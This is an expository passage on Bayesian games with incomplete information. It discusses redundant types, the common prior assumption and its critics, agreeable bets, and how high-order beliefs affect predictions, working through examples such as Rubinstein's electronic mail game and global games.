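Liu (2009), in *On redundant types and Bayesian formulation of incomplete information*, shows that, under a mild condition called separativity, every type structure with redundant types corresponds to one without them that has a larger space of basic uncertainty. Leaving out what was added to that space gives the original belief hierarchies. On this account, redundant types are a sign that the model contains a source of correlation the modeller hasn't described.

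Dekel and Siniscalchi prefer to include hard information in the basic uncertainty. They also mention the view that the correlated version of the solution concept gives the same result as the independent one once certain kinds of unmodelled correlation are added. In Ann's example, the stamp adds this correlation. In the two-type model she has a reason to keep her money, which is available in the one-type model only under the correlated version.

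This partly reconciles the information reading with the view that a type represents only beliefs. Once the stamp is part of X, a hierarchy records which stamp Bob has seen, and we don't need to give him two types with the same beliefs. But we can add the stamp only if we know it exists.

### Beliefs about what one would learn

Ely and Pęski keep the independent version of rationalizability. They show that to determine a type's rationalizable actions in two-player games, we need to know its hierarchy of *conditional* beliefs, which they call a Δ-hierarchy, and not just its ordinary hierarchy.

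A player's first-level conditional belief is a probability distribution over what she would believe about the payoff state after learning the other player's type. In the example with coins, Ann would learn the state for certain if she saw Bob's coin, so she thinks it equally likely that she would become certain of the positive state or certain of the negative one. In the model without coins, Bob has only one type, so she would learn nothing from it and is sure that she would still think the two states equally likely. Her first-level conditional belief therefore differs between the two models, even though her ordinary first-order belief is the same.

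The second level is a joint distribution over the other player's first-level belief and what the player would believe after learning the other's type. Higher levels continue as in an ordinary hierarchy.

Ely and Pęski explain in the working-paper version of their article that a player's hierarchy in H* already determines these conditional beliefs, which are what the player would believe about the state after learning the other player's hierarchy. In other type spaces, two types with the same ordinary hierarchy can have different conditional beliefs.

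Ely and Pęski prove that two types have the same interim independent rationalizable actions in every two-player game if and only if they have the same Δ-hierarchy. Ann's type after heads and her type after tails have the same Δ-hierarchy, so the same actions are rationalizable for both. The prediction changes only when we merge each player's two types into one, because the players can then no longer coordinate with their coins. Describing each type by its beliefs about everything, including the other player's type labels, would be simpler, but it would treat Ann's two types as different although they have the same rationalizable actions in every game. The labels would also have no meaning outside the particular model.

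Dekel and Siniscalchi call the result "intriguing and surprising" but don't see how anyone could elicit a Δ-hierarchy from a player's choices. Its first level describes a player's beliefs about their own beliefs, the introspective beliefs that Dekel and Siniscalchi exclude. It also depends on what the player would learn from the other player's *type*, and therefore on which type space the modeller chose.

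Ely and Pęski suggest naming a set of actions for Bob and asking Ann which joint distributions of his action and the state she could face. With the coins, Bob could choose *a* exactly when the state is positive, but without them Ann would answer that his choice is independent of the state.

If the types are real signals, we can also use a bet to find out what Ann would believe after seeing a red stamp. In the oil game, we could sell her a ticket that pays $1 if the oil is on the left, and refund her money if Bob's stamp is blue. The most she would pay, which is $1, reveals that belief. But we could settle the bet only by looking at Bob's map. If Bob-red and Bob-blue are just two rows in a modeller's table, there is no stamp to look at, and Dekel and Siniscalchi's objection seems right.

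Δ-hierarchies also don't determine what can happen in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In Aumann's version of chicken, everyone knows the payoffs, so all types have the same Δ-hierarchy. The mediator's private instructions act as redundant types and let the firms earn more than they would by randomizing independently. Redundant types can therefore add equilibria even when the payoffs are known, but they can't make new actions rationalizable, because there is no unknown payoff state for a player's conjecture to depend on.

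### Independent of the oil, given what?

Battigalli and colleagues explain why redundant types enlarge the set of actions allowed by the independent version. They consider models in which each type is a piece of information, x_i. The independent version then requires each player's belief μ to satisfy

μ(θ, a_-i | x_-i) = μ(θ | x_-i) · μ(a_-i | x_-i)

where θ is the part of the payoff state that no player knows. Once Ann takes Bob's information into account, his action must tell her nothing more about where the oil is.

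In the oil game, Ann's belief that Bob always misses meets this condition. If the stamp is red, she is certain that the oil is on the left, so learning Bob's choice wouldn't change her belief. But if we ignore the stamp, his choice and the oil's location are perfectly correlated. When a model contains more signals, they can explain more correlation, so the condition rules out less. Extra signals don't affect the correlated version because it never imposes the condition.

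Dekel and Siniscalchi use the same formula but replace Bob's information with his *hierarchy*. Since Bob-red and Bob-blue have the same hierarchy, Ann can't treat them differently, and his choice must be independent of the oil in her view. She then has to invest in both models. The three approaches give the following predictions:

| What Ann's belief about Bob's choice can depend on | Bob has one type | Bob has two redundant types |
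|---|---|---|
| His type (interim independent rationalizability) | Invests | Either action |
| His type and the oil (interim correlated rationalizability) | Either action | Either action |
| His hierarchy of beliefs about the oil | Invests | Invests |

The predictions in the first row differ. This is unacceptable if types are only labels for hierarchies, because the predictions within a row should then be the same, but it makes sense if types are stamps.

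Battigalli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They want to derive each solution concept from *expressible* assumptions, which are built from actions, facts about payoffs, the players' information, and beliefs about these at every level. They can do this for the correlated version in any type space, and for the independent version if the types are information. They found no way to do it for the independent version in general type spaces, where a type is partly defined by its beliefs about other types, and those types may have nothing outside the model to identify them.

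### What the analyst has to decide

Before choosing a solution concept, an analyst has to decide what the types in the model stand for and, if they are signals, whether the list is complete. An engineer who designs a market and controls every message the traders receive may be able to list all the signals, and can then reasonably use the independent version. An outsider studying two oil companies usually can't list them all, because either company might have a map, a consultant or a rumour that the outsider doesn't know about. The correlated version allows for such unlisted signals, as does *Bayes correlated equilibrium* for equilibrium predictions.

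If types are only hierarchies, the analyst shouldn't use the independent version in a model with redundant types, because the answer would depend on how many copies of a type the modeller wrote down. The analyst can either allow any correlation or openly assume that each player's action is independent of the payoff state given that player's hierarchy. This assumption gives sharper predictions, but it is a substantive claim about what the players expect of each other.

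Merging types can also be a hypothesis about how people behave. Cianciaruso and Germano study players who act as if they couldn't tell two of their own types apart when those types have the same beliefs up to some order. If Bob were such a player, he would ignore the colour of his stamp even though he can see it. We could test whether real people do this by giving subjects a signal that is uninformative alone but useful in combination with someone else's, like the coins in Ely and Pęski's game.

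## Does the stage before players learn their types mean anything?

Before Bob received his stamped map, he could have wondered what colour the stamp would be. A state of mind need not have an earlier stage like this. If Bob is an optimist by temperament, there may never have been a time when he was waiting to find out whether he would be one. Battigalli remarks that economic models often leave it unclear whether types represent only private information or also beliefs that go beyond it.

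Whether the ex ante stage took place matters for the common prior, which economists usually introduce as the belief that all the players held at that stage. If the stage did take place, we can ask whether the players shared a belief then. Otherwise, it isn't obvious what we are assuming about the players when we assume a common prior.

### Harsanyi's case for consistent beliefs

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* proves that a consistent game, meaning one with a common prior, has essentially only one such prior. The demand example shows why. Ann-high thinks a correct report is three times as likely as a mistaken one, which fixes the ratio between the two cells in her row of the joint table. Bob-low's beliefs do the same for his column, and Ann-low's for her row. The four cells must therefore be in the proportions 3 : 1 : 3 : 1. Since they add up to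 1, they are 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 1/8.

Bob-high's beliefs, which we haven't used yet, could have contradicted this answer, but they agree with it. *How common are common priors?* (Hellman and Samet, 2012) turns this check into a general test. If every type gives positive probability to every state it can't rule out, a finite model has a common prior exactly when all chains of such comparisons between the same two states give the same ratio.

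Harsanyi recommended using a consistent model unless there is a special reason not to. An analyst can often follow this advice by adding information to a player's type. Suppose again that Ann thinks Bob's report is right 3/4 of the time and Bob thinks it is right 9/10 of the time. Perhaps Bob has seen the research firm's track record and Ann hasn't. If we add the track record to Bob's type, his greater confidence comes from his information.

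But then Ann should not keep her estimate at 3/4 once she knows that Bob's is 9/10, since his confidence is evidence of a good track record. More generally, Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal.

To see why, take the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. It divides into groups of states that Ann can't tell apart, and in each group she gives the event probability 3/4. A common prior's probability for the event within the whole set is an average over these groups, so it must also be 3/4. The same argument with Bob's groups gives 9/10, but a single distribution can't give the event both probabilities within the same set.

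The mathematics doesn't require a consistent model, since Selten's game works without a common prior. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) gives a continuity condition on beliefs under which an equilibrium exists without a common prior.

A more practical defence of the assumption is that without it a model can explain too much. Hellman quotes the complaint that different priors are "capable of generating virtually any outcome". A theorem in Battigalli's lecture slides makes this more precise. In finite games, every Bayesian equilibrium uses only rationalizable actions, and if we can choose each player's prior separately, some Bayesian game has an equilibrium in which every rationalizable action appears. So "any outcome" means any rationalizable outcome, which in some games is nearly everything and in others is a single action. But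 wanting sharper predictions is not evidence that players' beliefs are consistent.

### Gul's dilemma

Aumann (1987) proved that rationality and a common prior imply correlated equilibrium, and concluded that equilibrium is unavoidable for anyone who takes a Bayesian view of the world. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objected that this conclusion fails on either interpretation of the model.

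On one interpretation, the model represents the players' current belief hierarchies. The states other than the actual one only help describe those hierarchies, so nobody was ever in a position to hold beliefs about which state would occur. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* argues that this makes the prior stage meaningless and Aumann's main assumption and conclusion impossible to interpret.

On the other interpretation, the prior stage is real and the players had beliefs then. Gul calls this "distinctively non-Bayesian". Savage's axioms require each person's preferences to be orderly, but they allow two people with the same information to have different probabilities. A Bayesian player therefore has no general reason to share anyone else's prior. In Aumann's model, the prior also covers the player's own future action, and as we saw with the ticket on Bob's expansion, a bet can't measure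 that kind of belief.

Aumann replied in the same year. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* quotes his defence that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". This is a standard for reasonable belief, and we can apply it to people who never went through a prior stage. If Bob is more confident than Ann because he was born an optimist, he has learned nothing that she hasn't, so by this standard one of them should change their mind.

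But the standard goes beyond Savage's axioms, so it doesn't answer Gul's objection that a Bayesian could reject it. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris asks why economists accept personal utilities but not truly personal probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both. For example, nobody insists that two people with the same information should have the same taste for risk.

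Aumann's principle also supports less than the usual models assume. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that this sort of argument shows at most that rational people update on the same prior, not that they know what the prior is, let alone that it is common knowledge.

Other authors focus on the hierarchy interpretation. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, calls the worlds other than the actual one "fictitious constructs". Dekel and Gul (1997) complained that ideas such as a common prior seem to depend on "giving the artificially constructed states more meaning than they have". Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, considers Aumann's defence purely formal and proposes reinterpreting the common prior assumption as the claim that players reason symmetrically.

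Lecouteux (2018), in *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players*, argues that players' priors are "a mere mathematical artefact" and that common belief in rationality amounts to equilibrium play. On his account, Bayesian game theory takes people who are already committed to playing an equilibrium and restates their choices in Bayesian language, rather than describing people who form beliefs and then choose the best reply.

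He may be right that nobody ever held the prior. But if a prior exists for some combinations of beliefs and not for others, we can still learn something about people's actual beliefs from whether one exists.

### Two firms without a common prior

Suppose Ann and Bob each run a firm whose costs are either low or high, and each knows their own firm's costs. Ann is type a1 if her costs are low and a2 if they are high, and Bob is likewise b1 or b2. Ann thinks their costs are probably alike because they use the same suppliers, but Bob thinks their costs probably differ because there isn't enough cheap labour for both firms.

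| Type | Probability that the other's costs are low | Probability that the other's costs are high |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| a2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| b1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| b2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Ann's and Bob's beliefs can't come from a common prior P. Let P(a1, b2) = x. Ann's type a1 considers b1 twice as likely as b2, so P(a1, b1) = 2x. Bob's type b1 considers a2 twice as likely as a1, so P(a2, b1) = 4x. Type a2 considers b2 twice as likely as b1, so P(a2, b2) = 8x. Type b2 considers a1 twice as likely as a2, so P(a1, b2) = 16x. Then x = 16x, so x = 0 and all four probabilities are 0, which is impossible because they must sum to 1.

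Suppose someone now offers them an even bet of $1 on whether their costs are alike, to be settled from their audited accounts. Ann bets that they are alike and Bob that they are different. Whatever her type, Ann expects to gain

2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3

of a dollar. Bob thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the costs differ, so he also expects to gain 1/3 of a dollar. Both accept, and it is common belief that both expect to gain, although whatever one wins the other loses.

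The audited accounts matter because they can settle the bet. If the numbers 1 and 2 were only labels in a modeller's table, nothing could settle it, and both of Ann's types would have the same belief hierarchy, as would both of Bob's. As with Carol's two types earlier, Dekel and Siniscalchi could then say that the hierarchies are consistent with a common prior and that Ann and Bob disagree only about labels.

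### Consistency as a property of present beliefs

The bet is possible because there is no common prior. An *agreeable bet* is a set of payments that, in every state, add up to zero and give every player a positive expected gain. In a finite model, a common prior exists if and only if there is no agreeable bet. Morris presented a result of this kind in a 1991 thesis, and Yossi Feinberg independently reached an equivalent one a few years later.

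One direction is easy to prove. If there were a common prior, we could use it to average each player's expected gain over all the states. Every player's average would be positive, so their sum would be positive. But the payments add up to zero in every state, so the sum must be zero. Therefore there is no common prior.

Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, explains the other direction geometrically. The priors that fit a player's beliefs are all the weighted averages of that player's types. In the example, both of Ann's types give probability 2/3 to the costs being alike, so every average of them does too. Every prior that fits Bob's beliefs gives it 1/3. The two sets of priors therefore have no point in common, and a probability of 1/2 separates them, which corresponds to the even bet. In any finite model where the players' sets of priors have no common point,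 we can use a similar separation to find what payments to offer.

No one has to remember an earlier stage for this to work. Hellman and Pintér (2024) even write, in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, that "posteriors are prior to priors". They imagine five states. Player 1 learns whether the state is among the first three or the last two, and player 2 learns whether it is among the first two or the last three. If both start by considering the five states equally likely, each ends up with equal probabilities for the states that remain. But player 1 would end up with the same beliefs after starting with 1/6 for each of the first three states and 1/4 for each of the last two. The players would behave the same way from then on despite the different history, so it matters only whether they *could* have started from a common prior.

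Samet found another test, which uses expectations about expectations. In the original demand example, we can apply it to a quantity that is 1 if demand is high and 0 if it is low. Ann-high's expectation of this quantity is 1. Bob-high's expectation of Ann's expectation is 3/4. Ann-high's expectation of Bob's expectation of Ann's expectation is 5/8, and the next step gives 9/16. The sequence approaches 1/2, the probability of high demand under the common prior. It also approaches 1/2 if we begin with Bob's expectation instead of Ann's.

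In the example of the disputed costs, let the quantity be 1 if the firms' costs are alike and 0 otherwise. Ann always expects 2/3, so Bob's expectation of her expectation is 2/3, and so is every later expectation in the sequence. If the sequence starts with Bob's expectation instead, every expectation is 1/3. *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* (2020) explains that a common prior exists when, for every quantity, the limit is the same for every order of the players. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) calls this an "interim" characterization because it uses only the beliefs that players have after receiving their signals.

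### Disagreement that is hard to see

In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* (1996), Bonanno and Nehring respond to the doubts of Gul, Dekel and Lipman, which were already circulating in draft, by looking for a meaning of a common prior that doesn't refer to an earlier stage. When everyone's beliefs are common knowledge, a common prior means that everyone has the same beliefs. Players with private information can't have all the same beliefs, but we can still require them to agree on the aspects of their beliefs that are common knowledge.

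Gul's example shows why agreement about the probabilities of events isn't enough to guarantee a common prior. Ann knows whether it is raining. Bob doesn't, and he gives rain a probability of either 40% or 50%. Ann thinks each of these equally likely, whatever the weather. All of this is common knowledge. There is no event for which the two players have commonly known and different probabilities, so Aumann's 1976 theorem doesn't rule out a common prior. Yet none exists, because Ann's beliefs require the weather to be independent of Bob's opinion, while Bob thinks rain is less likely when he says 40% than when he says 50%.

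Bonanno and Nehring find the disagreement with a suitably chosen quantity, which we can treat as a ticket that pays the following amounts:

| | Bob gives rain 40% | Bob gives rain 50% |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining | 0 cents | 22 cents |
| It is dry | 20 cents | 2 cents |

Ann averages the two amounts in her row, so the ticket is worth 11 cents to her in any weather. If Bob gives rain a 40% chance, the ticket is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12 cents to him, and if he gives rain a 50% chance, it is worth 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 2 = 12 cents. Ann would sell him the ticket for 11½ cents.

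Bonanno and Nehring count a commonly known difference in beliefs as a disagreement only if it concerns an aspect of belief that averaging preserves, meaning that if two distributions give the aspect the same value, any mixture of them does too. This includes expected values but excludes degrees of certainty. If Bob knows whether demand is high and Ann doesn't, they differ in how certain they are, but only because Bob has information that Ann lacks. Bonanno and Nehring prove that two players have no such disagreement exactly when a weak form of common prior exists.

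This is a good answer to half of Gul's dilemma. On the hierarchy reading, accepting a common prior means accepting that the players do not agree to disagree about anything, which is a claim about their present beliefs. Bonanno and Nehring acknowledge two limits to this answer. First, the weak form allows a prior that gives probability zero to the players' actual beliefs. To rule this out, they also have to assume that the players' beliefs are true and that this is common belief, which is a claim about the world as well as about how the beliefs fit together. Second, with three or more players, the condition becomes that there is no agreeable bet among the whole group. They doubt that this still means "equality of beliefs", and they aren't sure it makes sense without implicitly bringing back the ex ante stage.

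The other half of the dilemma remains, because knowing what a common prior means gives us no reason to expect one. Ann and Bob could hear each other's views on suppliers and labour, still disagree, and place their bet without violating any of Savage's axioms.

Real betting doesn't settle the matter either. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* discusses the worry that if traders have a common prior, differences in information alone can't explain large speculative markets. This suggests that many traders have different priors, but the paper also lists attitudes to risk, limited rationality, a lack of common knowledge and errors in communication as possible explanations. These explanations can be hard to distinguish by observing behaviour. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026) proves that an equilibrium between players with inconsistent beliefs can also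 be an equilibrium between players who have a common prior and different attitudes to risk.

### How much does a common prior rule out?

In one sense, requiring a common prior rules out almost all combinations of beliefs. With two types for each of two players, a modeller chooses four probabilities, one for each type. A common prior over the four cells has only three free numbers, because the cells must add up to 1, so it can't produce every combination of the four probabilities. If the beliefs are consistent with a common prior, slightly changing any one type's belief while leaving the others alone is enough to make them inconsistent. Hellman and Samet prove that in any finite type space where every player has at least two types, the consistent beliefs form a "nowhere dense" set, which is a standard way of saying that the set is very small.

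Lipman seems to reach the opposite conclusion by comparing players' hierarchies level by level. In his example, Ann owns an asset worth $1 or $2. It is common knowledge that Ann gives probability 2/3 to the lower value and Bob gives it 1/3, so they have no common prior. The asset is worth $1.33 to Ann and $1.67 to Bob, and both would gladly trade it for $1.50.

Lipman then makes copies of the two states and chooses new information for the players. With four copies of each, we get eight equally likely states, and the players can't tell apart the states within each of these groups:

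| Ann's groups | Bob's groups |
|---|---|
| low-1, low-2, high-1 | low-1, high-1, high-2 |
| low-3, low-4, high-2 | low-2, high-3, high-4 |
| high-3, high-4 | low-3, low-4 |

Suppose the true state is low-1. Ann gives the lower value probability 2/3 and Bob gives it 1/3, as before. Ann is also certain that Bob gives it 1/3, because this is true in low-1, low-2 and high-1, and Bob is certain that she gives it 2/3. The change appears at the third level, because Ann thinks the state might be low-2, in which case Bob would think it might be high-3, where Ann would be certain that the asset is worth $2.

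So a model with a common prior can match the first two levels of a disagreement, and with more copies it can match the first hundred. Lipman proves that, for any finite model in which the players agree about what is impossible, a model with a common prior can match their beliefs up to any finite level. Apart from that requirement, a common prior restricts only the infinite hierarchy as a whole. The bets we used to elicit Bob's beliefs level by level could therefore never confirm that he and Ann lack a common prior if we had their answers only up to some finite level.

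### When the two stages disagree

In finite models, the ex ante stage is a harmless fiction, because the test for a common prior gives the same answer with or without it. This can fail when there are infinitely many states. Hellman and Levy's *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* describes an example that Robert Simon discovered in 2000. The state is a point in the plane. Ann learns one coordinate and Bob the other, which leaves each of them with two equally likely points. If we move from a point to the other one in Ann's pair, then to the other one in Bob's pair, and so on, we never return to the start, so the points form a chain that is endless in both directions.

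The whole space has a common prior, which spreads probability evenly over it. But once a point has occurred, it is common knowledge which line the point is on, and no line has a common prior. Such a prior would have to give every point on the line the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1.

Hellman and Levy show that the players would also bet differently at the two stages. Suppose Ann wins $1 from Bob at one point of the line, loses $1.50 at the next, then wins $1.75, then loses $1.875, with the amounts rising towards $2 in one direction and shrinking in the other. If the larger amount in each of Ann's pairs is a win for her, the larger amount in each of Bob's pairs is a win for him, so both always expect to gain. Yet no agreeable bet exists for the whole space, because the bets on the separate lines can't be combined into one bet whose expected value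 is well defined. They prove that such discrepancies disappear, except on a set of lines with probability zero, if we can build all the events that could be common knowledge from a countable list.

Feinberg showed in 2000 that some infinite models have no common prior and no agreeable bet. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, consider a slightly weaker kind of bet, in which nobody ever expects to lose and somebody sometimes expects to gain. They construct two type spaces that have the same common prior and no other. One allows such a bet and the other doesn't, so the difference can't come from the prior. They prefer the term "consistency of beliefs", and say that under incomplete information the ex ante stage is "at most a fiction". For finite models like Ann and Bob's, the older language is still accurate if we read it as describing how present beliefs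 fit together.

### Whose welfare is ex ante welfare?

Economists often judge a policy by its effect on a player's ex ante payoff, which is the average payoff over the player's types, weighted by their probabilities. In the expansion game, following the report is worth 1/2 to Bob-high and 0 to Bob-low. Suppose a regulator proposes to give Bob-high another 0.4 and take 0.2 from Bob-low. Since each type has probability 1/2, Bob's ex ante payoff would rise by 0.1.

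If a type is a report that Bob receives, this average mattered to him before the report arrived, when he would have accepted the proposal as a favourable gamble. If Bob-high and Bob-low are instead an optimist and a pessimist by temperament, there was no earlier Bob who could have accepted it. The average then describes a population of firms, as in Harsanyi's prior lottery, and the proposal transfers money from one kind of firm to another. A regulator might still approve the proposal, but would have to justify it with a view about fairness between firms rather than by saying that Bob would have agreed.

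If types are only rows in a table, it isn't clear where the weights come from. By Samet's result, any weighted average of Bob's two rows is a prior that fits his beliefs, so he could be Bob-high with probability 1/2 or 99/100. The weights of 1/2 follow only if the prior must also fit Ann's beliefs, and her beliefs about Bob seem a strange basis for weighting his types. Without a common prior, the two players' beliefs don't determine the weights. For a commitment type, there is a problem even before we choose weights, because payoffs that merely restate its strategy don't measure how well off it is.

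One way to avoid the weights is to approve only changes that every type of every player prefers. This test makes sense whether types are reports or temperaments, because it uses only what players want and believe now. But the even bet on costs passes it. All four types expect to gain 1/3 of a dollar from the bet, even though it only moves a dollar from one firm to the other. A common prior would have excluded the bet, so the test is more convincing when the players' beliefs are consistent, even if they never held the prior.

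## How much can very high-order beliefs change a prediction?

Lipman's common-prior models can match a real disagreement through the first hundred levels of belief and differ from it only at higher levels. Whether this is a good match depends on how much those higher levels affect the players' actions. Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 *electronic mail game* is the standard example of a game in which higher levels have a large effect.

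### The electronic mail game

Suppose Ann's and Bob's firms each decide whether to invest in a new market. Holding back earns 0. Investing earns θ if the other firm also invests and θ − 1 if it doesn't. A firm that believes its rival will invest with probability p expects to earn θ − (1 − p) from investing, so it should invest if p is above 1 − θ.

The numbers here come from *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007). θ is equally likely to be −2/5 or 2/5. At −2/5, investing loses money whatever the rival does. At 2/5, a firm should invest only if it is at least 60% sure that its rival will. If it were common knowledge that θ is 2/5, the game would have one equilibrium in which both firms invest and another in which neither does.

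Only Ann sees θ. If it is 2/5, her computer automatically sends Bob's a message. His computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1/2 chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. A player's type is the number of messages that player's computer has sent or received:

| θ | Ann's type | Bob's type | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2/5 | Ann-0 | Bob-0 | 1/2 |
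| 2/5 | Ann-1 | Bob-0 | 1/4 |
| 2/5 | Ann-1 | Bob-2 | 1/8 |
| 2/5 | Ann-3 | Bob-2 | 1/16 |
| 2/5 | Ann-3 | Bob-4 | 1/32 |

The table goes on forever, and the probability halves with each row. We can now work out what each type does:

- Ann-0 knows that θ is −2/5, so she holds back.
- Bob-0 has received nothing. He gives Ann-0 probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. Even if Ann-1 would invest, he expects 2/3 × (−7/5) + 1/3 × 2/5 = −4/5 from investing, so he holds back.
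- Ann-1 knows that θ is 2/5 but has had no reply. Her message got lost with probability 2/3, and in that case she faces Bob-0, who holds back. The chance that Bob invests is at most 1/3, so she expects at most 2/5 − 2/3 = −4/15 and holds back.
- Bob-2 thinks it 2/3 likely that he faces Ann-1, so he holds back for the same reason.

The same step applies to every later type. Ann-101 knows that θ is 2/5, knows that Bob knows it, and so on through 101 levels, but she still holds back.

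A more reliable connection doesn't get the players to invest. If only one message in a thousand gets lost, the computers exchange about a thousand messages on average. But a reply can get lost only if the message before it arrived, so a player waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely that their own message was lost. The player therefore puts the chance that the rival received it below 1/2, and investing requires 3/5. According to *Faulty Communication*, the conclusion also holds with more realistic timing of messages, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together.

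If we replace −2/5 with 6/5, a value at which investing is better whatever the rival does, Ann-0 invests. Bob-0 thinks it 2/3 likely that he faces her, so he invests. Ann-1 thinks it 2/3 likely that she faces Bob-0, which is more than the 3/5 she needs, so she invests too, and so does every later type. The two versions of Ann-101 agree that θ is 2/5 at each of the first 101 levels, but one has to hold back and the other has to invest.

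If each message is lost with probability ε, a player who gets no reply assigns probability 1/(2 − ε) to their own message having been lost. The chain that leads to investing works only if this probability is above 3/5, which requires ε to be above 1/3.

### Nearly accurate signals

In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a similar effect without messages. In their *global game*, each firm observes θ with a small independent error. Without the error, both actions would be rationalizable whenever θ is between 0 and 1. With a small error, a firm has to invest if its signal is above 1/2 and hold back if it is below 1/2.

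To see why, suppose that all values of θ over a wide range are equally likely. A firm whose signal is below 0 expects to lose money by investing, so it holds back. A firm whose signal is just above 0 thinks its rival's signal is about as likely to be lower as higher, so it sees a roughly 1/2 chance that its rival will hold back. Its expected payoff from investing is then at most about −1/2, so it holds back too. The same reasoning applies to firms with slightly higher signals, and continues up to a signal of 1/2, where a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to invest or hold back expects to break even. Similar reasoning starting from signals above 1, where investing is always profitable, shows that firms with signals above 1/2 invest.

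The cutoff depends on how the firms get their information. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin added a public forecast y, which Weinstein and Yildiz use as an example. The private signals become so accurate that a firm hardly needs the forecast to estimate θ. Yet in the limit the cutoff x solves

x = Φ(√π · (x − y))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the forecast is 0, firms invest only when their signals are above about 0.95. If it is 1, they invest whenever their signals are above about 0.05. Two firms that both know θ is very close to 1/2 will therefore hold back after a gloomy forecast and invest after a cheerful one. The forecast adds little to what a firm knows about θ, but it affects whether the firm expects its rival's signal to be higher or lower than its own.

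### Any rationalizable action can become the only one

Weinstein and Yildiz proved that these examples illustrate something general. They make a *richness assumption*: for every action a_i there is a payoff state θ at which a_i is strictly best whatever the others do. In symbols,

u_i(θ, a_i, a_-i) > u_i(θ, b_i, a_-i) for every b_i ≠ a_i and every a_-i

If an action a_i is rationalizable, in the correlated sense, for a type t_i from a finite model, then there is a sequence of types whose beliefs approach those of t_i at every level, and a_i is the only rationalizable action for each type in the sequence.

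The simplest case of the proof is a chain like the one in the mail game. Suppose we want a type that has to invest even though its beliefs are very close to common belief that θ is 2/5. We begin with a Bob who is certain that θ is 6/5, so he invests. The second type is an Ann who is certain that θ is 2/5 and that she faces this Bob. She invests because she is certain that he will. The third is a Bob who is certain that θ is 2/5 and that he faces this Ann, and the chain continues in the same way. The hundredth type agrees with common belief in 2/5 through its first 99 levels, and investing is its only rationalizable action. If the chain begins instead with a Bob who is certain that θ is −2/5, every type in it holds back.

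In the general proof, a_i is the best reply to some belief about θ and the others' actions. Weinstein and Yildiz replace each of those actions with a type whose only rationalizable action is that one, and give player i the same probabilities over these types. This leaves player i's beliefs about θ unchanged but allows only one conjecture about the others' behaviour. Each repetition of the construction moves the change in beliefs up one level. A preliminary step breaks ties by giving a little probability to states where the desired action is dominant.

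The types in this chain hold false beliefs about each other, but the theorem doesn't require them to. Common-prior models can match any finite number of levels of beliefs, so Weinstein and Yildiz can choose all the nearby types from finite models with a common prior.

The theorem applies only when a type has several rationalizable actions. If a type has only one, every type close enough to it has that same one. In the opening demand example, two rounds of deletion were enough to show that Bob follows his report. Any type whose first two levels of belief are nearly the same as Bob-high's must therefore expand, whatever it believes at higher levels. When Ann learned nothing about demand, both actions were rationalizable for both players. High-order beliefs can then decide the outcome, since expanding is dominant in high demand and holding back is dominant in low demand.

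Weinstein and Yildiz also show that types with a single rationalizable action form an open and dense set. Every type is arbitrarily close to types in this set, and a type in the set stays there if we change its beliefs slightly. A type with several rationalizable actions is on a border between regions where different actions are uniquely rationalizable. The result depends on how we measure closeness, so it doesn't mean that types with several rationalizable actions are rare in practice.

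### Measuring closeness by behaviour

Ann-101's beliefs, compared level by level, are close to those she would have under common knowledge, but her actions are not. *Topologies on types* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2006) defines a *strategic topology*, in which types are close if they behave alike in every game.

To make this precise, they allow small mistakes. An action is ε-rationalizable if it survives repeated deletion when players accept any action whose expected payoff is within ε of the best. Let h(t | a, G) be the smallest ε for which type t can choose action a in game G. The distance between two types is

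d(t, t′) = Σ_m β^m · sup |h(t | a, G) − h(t′ | a, G)|

where β is between 0 and 1, and the supremum covers every game with m actions per player and payoffs within a fixed bound, and every action in it. In the original mail game, if it is common knowledge that θ is 2/5, h is 0 for investing. For Ann-1, Ann-3 and all of Ann's later types, h is 4/15, the loss we calculated for Ann-1. More messages never reduce it, so these types don't approach common knowledge in the strategic topology.

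Dekel and colleagues prove that finite types, those that belong to a finite type space, are dense in this topology. Mertens and Zamir had shown that finite types can approximate any type's beliefs, and the new result means that finite types can also approximate its behaviour. For the proof, Dekel and colleagues choose finitely many games that come close to representing all games with a given number of actions. They record each type's values of h in those games, rounded to a fixed precision, and merge types with the same record, which leaves finitely many types. Games with more actions may need a finer approximation, since no single finite type can match an infinite type's behaviour in all games at once.

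Dekel and colleagues use a trade that loses money overall to show that finite types with a common prior are not dense. There are two states. If both players agree to trade, Ann gains 1 and Bob loses 2 in the first state, while Bob gains 1 and Ann loses 2 in the second. A player who refuses earns 0, and a player who agrees when the other refuses loses 2. Both may agree if it is common belief that each player is certain of the state that favours them.

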